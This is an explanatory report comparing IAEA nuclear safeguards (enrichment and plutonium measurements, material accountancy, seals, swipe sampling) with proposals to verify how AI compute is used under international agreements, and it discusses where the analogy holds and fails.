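# Telling weapons use from civilian use in nuclear materials and in AI compute

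## What do nuclear safeguards check, and why are AI chips compared with uranium?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They exist because nuclear power and weapons programmes share much of their material and equipment. AI chips pose a similar problem, because a data centre can use them to train a new model, answer questions from paying customers or do work for an army. A government that accepted limits on any of these uses would want to know whether its rivals were complying. Many people in AI policy have looked to the nuclear field for a model. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons now appears throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and press coverage.

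The usual objection to comparing AI chips with uranium is that civilian and military uses are clearly separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. Judging either part of that claim requires some knowledge of how a state turns uranium ore into a bomb.

### From ore to weapons material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). These are isotopes, forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 is the valuable one because neutrons of any energy can split its nucleus, which a chain reaction depends on. Mines and ore-processing plants usually supply uranium as a concentrated oxide called yellowcake.

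Natural uranium contains too small a share of uranium-235 for most power reactors, so an enrichment plant raises that share. The IAEA calls the product low-enriched if the share is below 20% and high-enriched if it is 20% or more. In the reactor, uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The operator eventually removes the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, and either stores it or sends it to a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the fission waste.

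A state has two routes to weapons material. It can keep enriching uranium well past what a power reactor needs, or it can irradiate uranium in a reactor and reprocess the fuel to extract plutonium. Each step on both routes also has a civilian use. Even separated plutonium has one, since some reactors burn it mixed with uranium.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that acquiring the uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Safeguards therefore focus on these materials, which are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

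### The treaty bargain and the aim of inspection

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to nuclear energy, and every party promises to share peaceful technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) keep their weapons under the treaty and have no duty to open their whole nuclear industry to inspectors. They list facilities they are willing to have inspected, and the IAEA chooses from the list.

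For non-nuclear-weapon states, the treaty prohibits nuclear explosives but not all military uses of nuclear material. The safeguards agreements permit naval propulsion, so such a state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA.

The standard safeguards agreement turns the political promise into a technical aim. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes this aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The phrase's main terms have working definitions.

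A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the physical minimum. *Timely* refers to conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the conversion plants, rehearsed the processes and made every non-nuclear part. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives corresponding goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that material is missing.

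| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| High-enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium inside irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
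| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The closer a material is to use in a weapon, the smaller the amount that counts as significant and the sooner inspectors must detect that it is missing. These goals apply in full only where the IAEA has not yet concluded that a state is free of undeclared nuclear material, and the agency has since tailored its approach to each state, so the goals are better treated as a baseline than a timetable. Even under these goals, a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could, by the agency's own estimates, have weapon components before the next one. The IAEA says it offers "credible assurances", not certainty. For the agency's accounting checks, the 2001 glossary classes a 90% chance of detection as high and 20% as low.

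*Diversion* is the most important term for the comparison with AI. Under the safeguards agreements of non-nuclear-weapon states, it means removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors can therefore raise the alarm without finding a bomb or a plan for one. They can do so if eight kilograms of plutonium are missing and the state cannot explain where they went, whether the material left all at once or a few grams at a time over a year.

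In these states, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at sites it already inspects, and undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country. Counting declared material does little to help with the last of these.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes two practices that writers on AI often treat as one and call "nuclear verification".

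In nonproliferation verification, the IAEA checks whether a single state's civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states, usually rivals, that have agreed on a limit, such as a ceiling on the number of weapons, a ban on a type of missile, or an end to nuclear tests. Its methods vary widely. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles involved very intrusive inspections, while the system for detecting nuclear tests works entirely at a distance, through a network that Baker puts at about 300 sensor stations.

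Inspectors also have to establish different things in the two practices. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. They had to establish whether a missile was there and whether it was of the forbidden type, but not whether it was civilian. An IAEA inspector at an enrichment plant looks at equipment that the state has the right to run, and has to establish what the state is doing with it.

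AI proposals usually borrow the first practice. Panda observes that AI thinkers tend to apply the IAEA model to the computation that trains and runs AI models. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. Her counterpart to the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must file is a confidential inventory of the chips, servers and networking gear in a data centre. She rates this as hard to achieve for now because no international body has the authority to demand it.

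Some advocates draw on both arms control and nonproliferation. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* credits nuclear agreements to technology that let adversaries count warheads (arms control) and tell whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant (nonproliferation).

An AI agreement might well need to combine arms control with nonproliferation, though. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) works through a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let monitors watch it. The parties are rivals, each still free to develop the technology, as in arms control, but the monitors would be watching ordinary industrial sites that do mostly permitted work, as in nonproliferation. The NPT offers no precedent for that combination among the leading powers, since it exempts the five states with recognised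 arsenals from the full inspections that other members accept, whereas an AI agreement would most need to cover the states with the most chips.

### AI chips and the case for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, linked by fast connections. A group of chips that works as a single system is called a cluster.

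Clusters do two broad kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as chatbot answers. Some training also produces a lot of output. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer's software scores them and uses the scores to adjust the model.

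AI computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each completes per second, times the seconds they run. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, ten thousand chips complete 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. That is the training size at which the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to a general-purpose model. The same cluster could do a comparable amount of arithmetic in a month of serving customers.

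AI systems depend on data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them abroad in moments, but somebody has to make, ship, house and power computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) builds the best-known case for controlling compute on this contrast, and devotes an appendix to "The Compute-Uranium Analogy". The paper argues that compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of power; excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip; and quantifiable, because one can count chips and operations. It also argues that a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, so governments have few companies to monitor.

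Events since then have partly supported the argument, since a government can evidently write rules that count compute and withhold it. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a rule it released in November 2026 extends licensing to chips bound for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", American export law's measure for chips. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

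Enforcing them is harder. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The count of operations is also hard to verify. Laws based on the size of a training run rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking those figures in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute would miss some dangerous work that needs little of it, such as specialised AI for military use.

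Critics of the analogy add that nuclear material is much easier to trace than AI components, and that nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI has uses in nearly every branch of the economy. Panda and Chris LaRoche make both points in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika published in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*.

Inspectors would learn less about use from even a complete register of chips than from a complete register of plutonium. A kilogram of plutonium in a safeguarded store cannot also be in a warhead, so an inspector who finds it there knows it is not being used in one. A chip, however, can run both permitted and forbidden work without leaving its declared rack. The closer nuclear parallel is what the IAEA calls misuse. Its standard example is a state that puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, where some of it turns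 into plutonium, and then removes it. The declared items all stay in place, but the reactor has made plutonium, a physical substance that inspectors may find, whereas a forbidden computation leaves a file.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the word "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell a technology's forbidden use from its permitted one. Chip inventories, satellite images and electricity records can help a verifier find a large cluster, even if its uses are hard to distinguish. They help much less in determining what the cluster is doing when permitted and forbidden work run on the same machines.

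## Which physical marks separate weapons work from civilian work in a nuclear programme?

Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. From a plutonium sample, they can estimate how long the original fuel stayed in a reactor and when the plutonium was separated from it. These measurements can rule out some explanations for the material, though they cannot establish what a state intends. The materials closest to a weapon have few civilian uses.

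### Enrichment level

The 20% line between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium matters because the IAEA treats everything at or above it as *direct-use* material, which a state could use in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. The line is a convention and doesn't mark an abrupt change in the uranium. It is well below the enrichment of about 90% usually called "weapons-grade".

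The IAEA also has a unit, the *effective kilogram*, that counts uranium more heavily the more enriched it is. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of 4% fuel comes to 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 90% comes to 810, about 500 times as much.

| Enrichment | IAEA category | Main civilian uses | One tonne, in effective kilograms |
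|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% (natural) | Indirect use | Fuel for reactors that use heavy water; feed for enrichment plants | 0.1 |
| About 3–5% | Indirect use | Fuel for most power reactors | 0.9–2.5 |
| 5% to just under 20% | Indirect use | Fuel for many research reactors and some new power-reactor designs | 2.5–40 |
| 20% to about 90% | Direct use | Some research reactors; production of some medical isotopes | 40–810 |
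| About 90% and above (weapons-grade) | Direct use | A small number of research reactors | 810 and above |

Some governments are trying to reduce civilian use of uranium enriched above 20%. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, describes plans to dilute Norway's remaining high-enriched uranium and a Belgian commitment to use less of it "when technically and economically feasible". As research reactors switch to low-enriched fuel, there are fewer civilian reasons to hold high-enriched uranium, so enrichment becomes a better guide to purpose.

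Inspectors usually start with *non-destructive assay*, which leaves the material intact. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at known energies. The inspector places a detector against a container, counts the rays at those energies and compares the count with one from a sample of known enrichment. Fairly simple portable detectors are often good enough.

For a more exact answer, the inspector takes a small sample and sends it to a laboratory for *destructive analysis*. A mass spectrometer turns the sample into a beam of charged atoms, separates them by mass and measures how much of each isotope is present. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, non-destructive methods measure the amount of nuclear material to within 1–10%, and destructive methods typically to within 0.1–1%. Non-destructive methods are precise enough to easily distinguish uranium enriched to 4% from uranium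 enriched to 60%. The extra precision of destructive analysis matters when someone may have removed a little material from each of many containers.

### Plutonium and the fuel it came from

Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium, so plutonium in used fuel is no sign of a weapons programme. The plutonium's mix of isotopes is more informative. Some of the plutonium-239 that forms in the fuel captures more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, then plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. The share of these heavier isotopes grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

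Weapons programmes have preferred plutonium with little plutonium-240, which builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Plutonium is conventionally called weapons-grade if less than about 7% of it is plutonium-240, and reactor-grade if the share is roughly 19% or more. A power company normally leaves fuel in for years to get as much heat from it as possible. An operator who repeatedly removes fuel much earlier gives up electricity the fuel could have produced, and needs to explain why.

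Inspectors measure the isotopes with high-resolution gamma-ray detectors, often made of very pure germanium. They can then find the mass with a calorimeter, which measures the heat the plutonium gives off as it decays. Each isotope releases heat at a known rate, so inspectors can calculate the mass from the total heat and the isotope shares. They can also find the mass by counting neutrons. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons almost at once, and a *coincidence counter* picks out these bursts from the background of single neutrons.

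Inspectors can also monitor how long fuel stays in a reactor. Many power reactors must shut down to refuel, some only every 18 months, and the IAEA can keep the core sealed in between. Other designs let the operator refuel while the reactor is running. At these, the IAEA can count the fuel bundles as they come out, using radiation detectors close to the core and along the route to the storage pool. At research reactors, it can measure the coolant's temperature and flow to calculate how much power the reactor has produced. An unexpected result may mean that the operator has been irradiating undeclared uranium.

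Plutonium's isotope mixture is evidence of how a state ran its reactor, but the IAEA does not treat any ordinary mixture as safe. The agency classes plutonium as direct-use material unless at least 80% of it is plutonium-238, an isotope used for heat sources in spacecraft. The significant quantity is eight kilograms for both weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium.

Reprocessing matters more for how quickly a state could act. A state without a reprocessing plant has no ready supply of separated plutonium, however many power reactors it runs. If inspectors are confident there is no plant, they have strong evidence that the state is not close to a plutonium weapon. A plant is harder to interpret because some states reprocess fuel for civilian reasons. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, built a very large plant at Rokkasho to recover plutonium for reactor fuel.

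A reprocessing plant also makes inspectors' work harder. Used fuel arrives as assemblies that inspectors can count and identify. The plant chops up and dissolves the assemblies, after which the plutonium is liquid in tanks and pipes, or powder.

### Material accountancy

*Material accountancy* is bookkeeping for nuclear material, which inspectors check with their own measurements. The operator divides a site into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, the operator also measures everything inside. The IAEA compares the stock the books predict with the stock on hand, and calls the difference *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

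MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the measured stock at the end. A year at an imaginary reprocessing plant might look like this:

| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start (PB) | 40 kg |
| Received in used fuel (X) | 500 kg |
| Shipped out as product and waste (Y) | 490 kg |
| Stock the books predict: 40 + 500 − 490 | 50 kg |
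| Stock measured at the end (PE) | 47 kg |
| MUF: 50 − 47 | 3 kg |

For sealed fuel assemblies in a storage pool, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure would call for an investigation. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, the IAEA expects some discrepancy, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and filters. MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

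Inspectors therefore ask whether MUF is larger than measurement error could explain. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects in a whole material balance, with a standard deviation of 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For the imaginary plant, 1% of 500 kilograms is 5 kilograms. A common test raises the alarm only if MUF is more than two standard deviations from zero, here 10 kilograms, so a MUF of 3 kilograms passes even if someone stole that material.

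As a plant grows, the percentage stays the same but the number of kilograms it represents rises. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, by the operator's specialists, gives the plant's planned capacity as 800 tonnes of uranium in used fuel a year. Critics of the plant have estimated how much plutonium this would yield annually. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gives a figure of up to 8 tonnes, and WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, estimates about 9 tonnes. Both are plausible, since plutonium makes up about 1% of used power-reactor fuel.

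A smaller Japanese plant, at Tokai, separated 259 kilograms in 2004, while Rokkasho's operator planned to separate about 3.5 tonnes in test runs alone, according to *Data*, a page from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo. The next table applies the IAEA's 1% to each quantity.

| Plant | Plutonium | One standard deviation (1%) | Alarm level (two standard deviations) | Alarm level in significant quantities |
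|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 5.2 kg | 0.6 |
| Rokkasho, planned tests | 3,500 kg | 35 kg | 70 kg | 9 |
| Rokkasho, full capacity | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 160 kg | 20 |

A loss of one significant quantity, eight kilograms, would have exceeded the alarm level at Tokai but would be too small to distinguish from measurement error at Rokkasho. If Rokkasho's measurement errors are normally distributed, a year's balance has about a 2.3% chance of showing a loss above the alarm level when nothing has been taken. If eight kilograms have been taken, the chance of an alarm rises only to about 2.9%. Lowering the alarm level to eight kilograms would require cutting the uncertainty across the whole plant to 0.05%, which is better than the best laboratory accuracy that Nuclear Engineering International gives for a single analysis.

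These figures are illustrative and do not describe Rokkasho's actual performance. The IAEA's 1% is based on operating experience from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. *Technical Review of Operator’s Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014) describes how the plant's laboratory analyses thousands of samples, partly for this purpose. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the output and measurement limits of the Barnwell plant in the United States already made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet in the late 1970s.

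Balancing the accounts more often helps detect a sudden theft. If the same 1% applied to each month's 667 kilograms at Rokkasho, the monthly alarm level would be about 13 kilograms. A theft of 24 kilograms at once would probably set off the alarm, but a thief who took two kilograms a month would probably not, and would have the same 24 kilograms after a year. Inspectors can add up the monthly results to look for a trend. Random errors partly cancel out in the total, but the error from an instrument that always reads slightly high does not.

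So far, the example assumes honest records. An operator could instead take plutonium from some containers and leave the books unchanged. The only way to catch this is to measure the containers, and the IAEA has a formula for how many to choose:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the smallest number a thief would have to tamper with to get the target amount, and β is the highest chance of missing them all that the IAEA will accept. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding two kilograms of plutonium. A thief who wants eight kilograms has to empty at least four. For a 90% chance of choosing at least one of those four, inspectors need to measure 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 containers.

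A more patient thief could take 40 grams of plutonium from every container. Any container the inspectors sampled would then be short, but by only 2%. Non-destructive assay might well miss such a small shortage, whereas laboratory analysis has a good chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore use quick measurements on many items and exact ones on a few.

Critics and defenders of large reprocessing plants disagree about how much the weakness in accountancy matters. Greenpeace argued in 2002 that the IAEA would be unable to detect the diversion of tens of kilograms a year at Rokkasho. CNIC adds that even if material unaccounted for (MUF) is below one significant quantity each year, it may add up to more over several years. In *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center calls for a ban on commercial reprocessing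 and large centrifuge plants unless there are highly credible assurances that inspectors would detect every significant diversion. According to CNIC, the Japanese government replies that accountancy is only one safeguard and that inspectors also have seals and surveillance.

The IAEA's own figures support the critics' claims about accountancy alone. Whether the whole system can detect a small diversion depends on the effectiveness of its other measures, which do not involve weighing plutonium.

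### Facility design, cameras and seals

A building limits what its operator can do, so the IAEA checks it before any nuclear material arrives. A state has to give the agency preliminary information when it decides to build a nuclear facility, and more as the design develops. The information covers the layout, the equipment, the form and quantity of nuclear material, and the material's route through the facility. The IAEA uses it to decide where to measure and to list the equipment the facility cannot operate without.

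In *design information verification*, inspectors visit the site and compare the building with the documents. They might find a pipe that leads out of a process line before the point where the IAEA measures the flow, or heavily shielded rooms that a fuel store would not need. The state would have to explain any feature that does not fit the declared purpose, though neither of these would prove that it wants a weapon. The IAEA has the right to repeat these checks until it confirms that the operator has removed or disabled the essential equipment, even if the plant shut down years earlier.

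Early access is particularly valuable at a reprocessing plant, because radiation keeps people out of much of the building once the plant starts operating. Talks on safeguards at Rokkasho began in 1988, when, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, no model existed for a plant of that size. An international forum spent the next four years working out recommendations.

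Seals, cameras and radiation detectors preserve what the IAEA calls *continuity of knowledge* between inspectors' visits. After measuring a container's contents, an inspector can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the contents usually don't need to be measured again. Some seals are simple devices with a unique number and pattern of marks. Others send a signal around a fibre-optic loop and record the time of every opening. Cameras watch the places where material could move, and radiation detectors at doorways register anything radioactive that passes through.

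The Japanese government's reply has some force here. Error in the yearly plutonium balance doesn't affect what a camera records. A thief would have to get the eight kilograms of plutonium out of the building, and a well-placed detector could detect it even though the accounts would still look normal.

A broken seal or a gap in the camera record does not show that anyone took anything, so the IAEA measures the material again to find out. This works well for a single container. But when plutonium is spread through the tanks and pipes of a large plant, inspectors have to rely on the same uncertain material balance that the cameras were supposed to support.

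### Environmental swipe samples

Accountancy, cameras and seals apply to material and places that the IAEA already knows about, but swipe samples can provide evidence of work that a state never declared. The inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square, which picks up millions of tiny dust particles, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. *Environmental sample analysis*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that this works because every process releases small amounts of material, however well the operator seals the equipment.

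Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas. When a little escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air to form solid specks with the same mix of isotopes as the gas. If the operator later enriches uranium to a different level, new specks settle among the old ones, but the old ones do not change. Radioactive decay hardly affects them either. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a speck loses only about one in 20 million of its uranium-235 atoms in 50 years.

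Laboratories analyse the cloths in two ways. In *bulk analysis*, they dissolve the whole sample and measure its average mix of isotopes, which is the more sensitive way to measure how much nuclear material is present. In *particle analysis*, they examine individual specks, each about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Suppose a cloth picks up 99 specks of 4% uranium and one speck of the same size at 60%. The average is 4.56%, which looks like ordinary reactor fuel. The laboratory would find the 60% speck only by measuring the specks separately.

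The IAEA says that particle analysis can also show whether the material has been irradiated, which process produced it and its age, meaning the time since it was last purified. In plutonium, for example, plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. If a reprocessing plant removes all the americium, five years later there will be about 27 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. That ratio would be evidence against a state's claim that it separated all its plutonium 20 years ago.

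Inspectors first used the method in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing had ruined a nuclear site and made normal accounting impossible, so they wiped cloths over the damaged equipment. The IAEA recounts that the samples contained uranium at every stage from depleted to highly enriched. Some of it was so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that experts thought nobody still used. According to another IAEA account, further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose the programme. Other samples showed that Iraq had secretly irradiated uranium and made very small amounts of plutonium.

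The IAEA now takes swipe samples at declared sites too. NS Energy, a trade publication, reports that inspectors at a centrifuge plant wipe surfaces in the process areas and sometimes, during unannounced visits, in the centrifuge halls. The IAEA then checks whether the particles match the enrichment levels the operator declared. NS Energy calls the method very accurate but slow and expensive, because the samples have to go to specialist laboratories. Swipe sampling is therefore better for detecting past work than for stopping a diversion in progress.

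Such sensitive tests can also pick up contamination from the inspectors. Staff assemble the sampling kits in a clean room, and inspectors work in pairs so that only one of them touches the cloth. Before they go in, they swipe their own hands and clothes so that the laboratory can check whether they brought in any strange particle that turns up later.

A positive result can justify hard questions even when it does not answer them. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations, and the IAEA (2022) reported uranium particles produced by human activity at all three and asked Iran to explain them. A negative result is weaker evidence. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, points out that a swipe gives information only about the exact spot the inspector wiped. Inspectors can combine swipes from several places into one sample, but they still have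 to choose the right building.

### Why these marks are hard to fake

Ordinary chemistry barely affects a material's isotope mix. A state can dissolve uranium, turn it into metal, ship it abroad or relabel the drum, and the uranium's enrichment will stay the same. To change the mix, the state needs an enrichment plant, a reactor or material with a different mix to blend in.

Blending is the easiest of these, but it reverses the enrichment that a weapon needs. To disguise one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium as 4% reactor fuel, a state would have to mix it with about 26 kilograms of natural uranium. The mixture would pass the test because it really would be reactor fuel, and the state would have to enrich it again before using it in a weapon.

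A state might instead put a dummy in place of the missing material. The dummy would have to match the original's weight and, depending on the test, its gamma rays, neutrons and heat. Inspectors choose which items to measure, so the state would have to prepare for tests on any of them. Each added measurement makes a convincing dummy harder to build, and making one that passes every test starts to require the same material the state wanted to remove.

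Cleaning a building is cheaper, and states have a reason to try it. The IAEA compares the task to cleaning a kitchen, where some trace remains however hard one scrubs. Because a laboratory may need only a few particles, the state has to remove nearly all of them from any place an inspector might wipe. Demolition and fresh concrete improve the state's chances, but they take time and can be visible from above.

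These advantages depend on access, because an inspector has to reach the material, or at least a surface it has touched, to take any of these measurements.

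## Where do the nuclear marks fail, and what do inspectors do then?

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has none. It draws those lines at enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium, which it says are done only to make bombs. An AI system, in contrast, could help one person design a drug and another make a neurotoxin.

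Bomb-grade uranium is a nearly reliable mark of weapons use because it has few civilian uses left. Reprocessing is not a reliable mark, since France reprocesses used fuel commercially and Japan built Rokkasho to do the same. The marks also omit ordinary enrichment plants, which make fuel for most of the world's power reactors and could go on to make bomb-grade uranium.

Klyman and Piliero's best evidence is the nuclear energy agreements that the United States has with nearly 50 countries. They describe the partners as receiving fuel, running it through light-water reactors (the most common kind) and agreeing not to enrich uranium, but few of the agreements rule out enrichment. The United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, while most partners only need American consent before they enrich or reprocess material covered by the agreement. An enrichment plant in the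 Emirates would therefore break the agreement whatever its purpose, but the same plant is lawful in Japan. The plant's machinery would not show whether it was allowed, because that depends on what the country has promised.

### What American officials thought

People have doubted that there is a natural line between the two uses since nuclear policy began. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, described peaceful and weapons development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The board of consultants that wrote it, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, also agreed unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would offer no security if it relied only on inspection and similar police methods.

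The consultants expected countries to keep competing as long as each ran its own plants, and they thought inspectors would struggle to judge a government's motives. They also doubted that an agency that only policed other people's work could attract capable staff. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safer work to national governments. Any country that then built its own enrichment plant would be in breach, and nobody would have to determine its motive. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it. Governments kept their plants, and from 1957 the IAEA took on the task of inspecting them.

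*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes several declassified American documents that express similar worries. Gerard Smith, who advised the secretary of state on atomic energy, wrote in 1955 that many countries would soon produce large amounts of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". The CIA judged in 1957 that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need little further investment to start a weapons programme. A 1963 intelligence estimate described the plutonium route as a "well-marked trail" that was at first "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1968, State Department planners concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be the closest to a bomb.

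These documents contradict the idea of a hard line, but they have limits as evidence. The 1963 judgement, from the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, covers only the "earlier stages" of the plutonium route. The same document forecast that nuclear weapons would not spread widely in the next ten years. Its analysts thought many states could achieve a basic capability, but did not expect all of them to go ahead. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the analysts put the cost of making two weapons a year at no more than $180 million in the money of the time.

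Vaynman and Volpe overstate their case when they write that there is "no technical basis" for a boundary between civil and military applications. A country with a tonne of 90% enriched uranium and no reactor that burns it would find it very hard to explain the material as civilian. The physical marks become clearer as a programme approaches a weapon, but the time left to respond shrinks. The IAEA estimates that converting low-enriched uranium into weapon components would take months, while converting highly enriched uranium metal would take days.

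### One enrichment plant, two products

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them. To enrich the uranium further, the operator can feed the product back through the same centrifuges or change how the pipes connect them.

Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into the early stages. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. The second column of the next table shows how many uranium-238 atoms remain with those seven at each enrichment level, if the plant loses none of the seven. The third column shows the share of the total effort of reaching 90%. It uses the industry's formula for *separative work* and assumes that the final waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 and that the plant recycles everything richer.

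| Enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | 0% |
| 4% (power-reactor fuel) | 168 | 74% |
| 20% | 28 | 92% |
| 60% | 5 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% |

The uranium in ordinary reactor fuel has already had about three-quarters of the enrichment work that a weapon's uranium needs. Enrichment plants are also large compared with what a weapons programme requires. A big power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 units of separative work to make. A significant quantity of uranium at 90% takes about 5,400 units, so a plant just large enough to supply one reactor could make about 20 significant quantities a year.

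Inspectors can still detect a change of product at a plant they visit, because the enrichment of the gas and of the dust around the machines would change too. They cannot infer the plant's purpose from its existence or size. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House that inspecting a centrifuge plant would involve continuous access to the perimeter of the process buildings, and measurements of the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out (quoted in Vaynman and Volpe). The operator would have to declare its product to give inspectors something to compare the output measurements with.

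### India's peaceful explosion

In May 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. That seemed less strange then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had both tried using nuclear explosions to dig craters and free natural gas, and under the NPT, members were to share any benefits.

The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. (Vaynman and Volpe's appendix says that the plutonium came from a fast breeder reactor, but India did not start one until 1985.)

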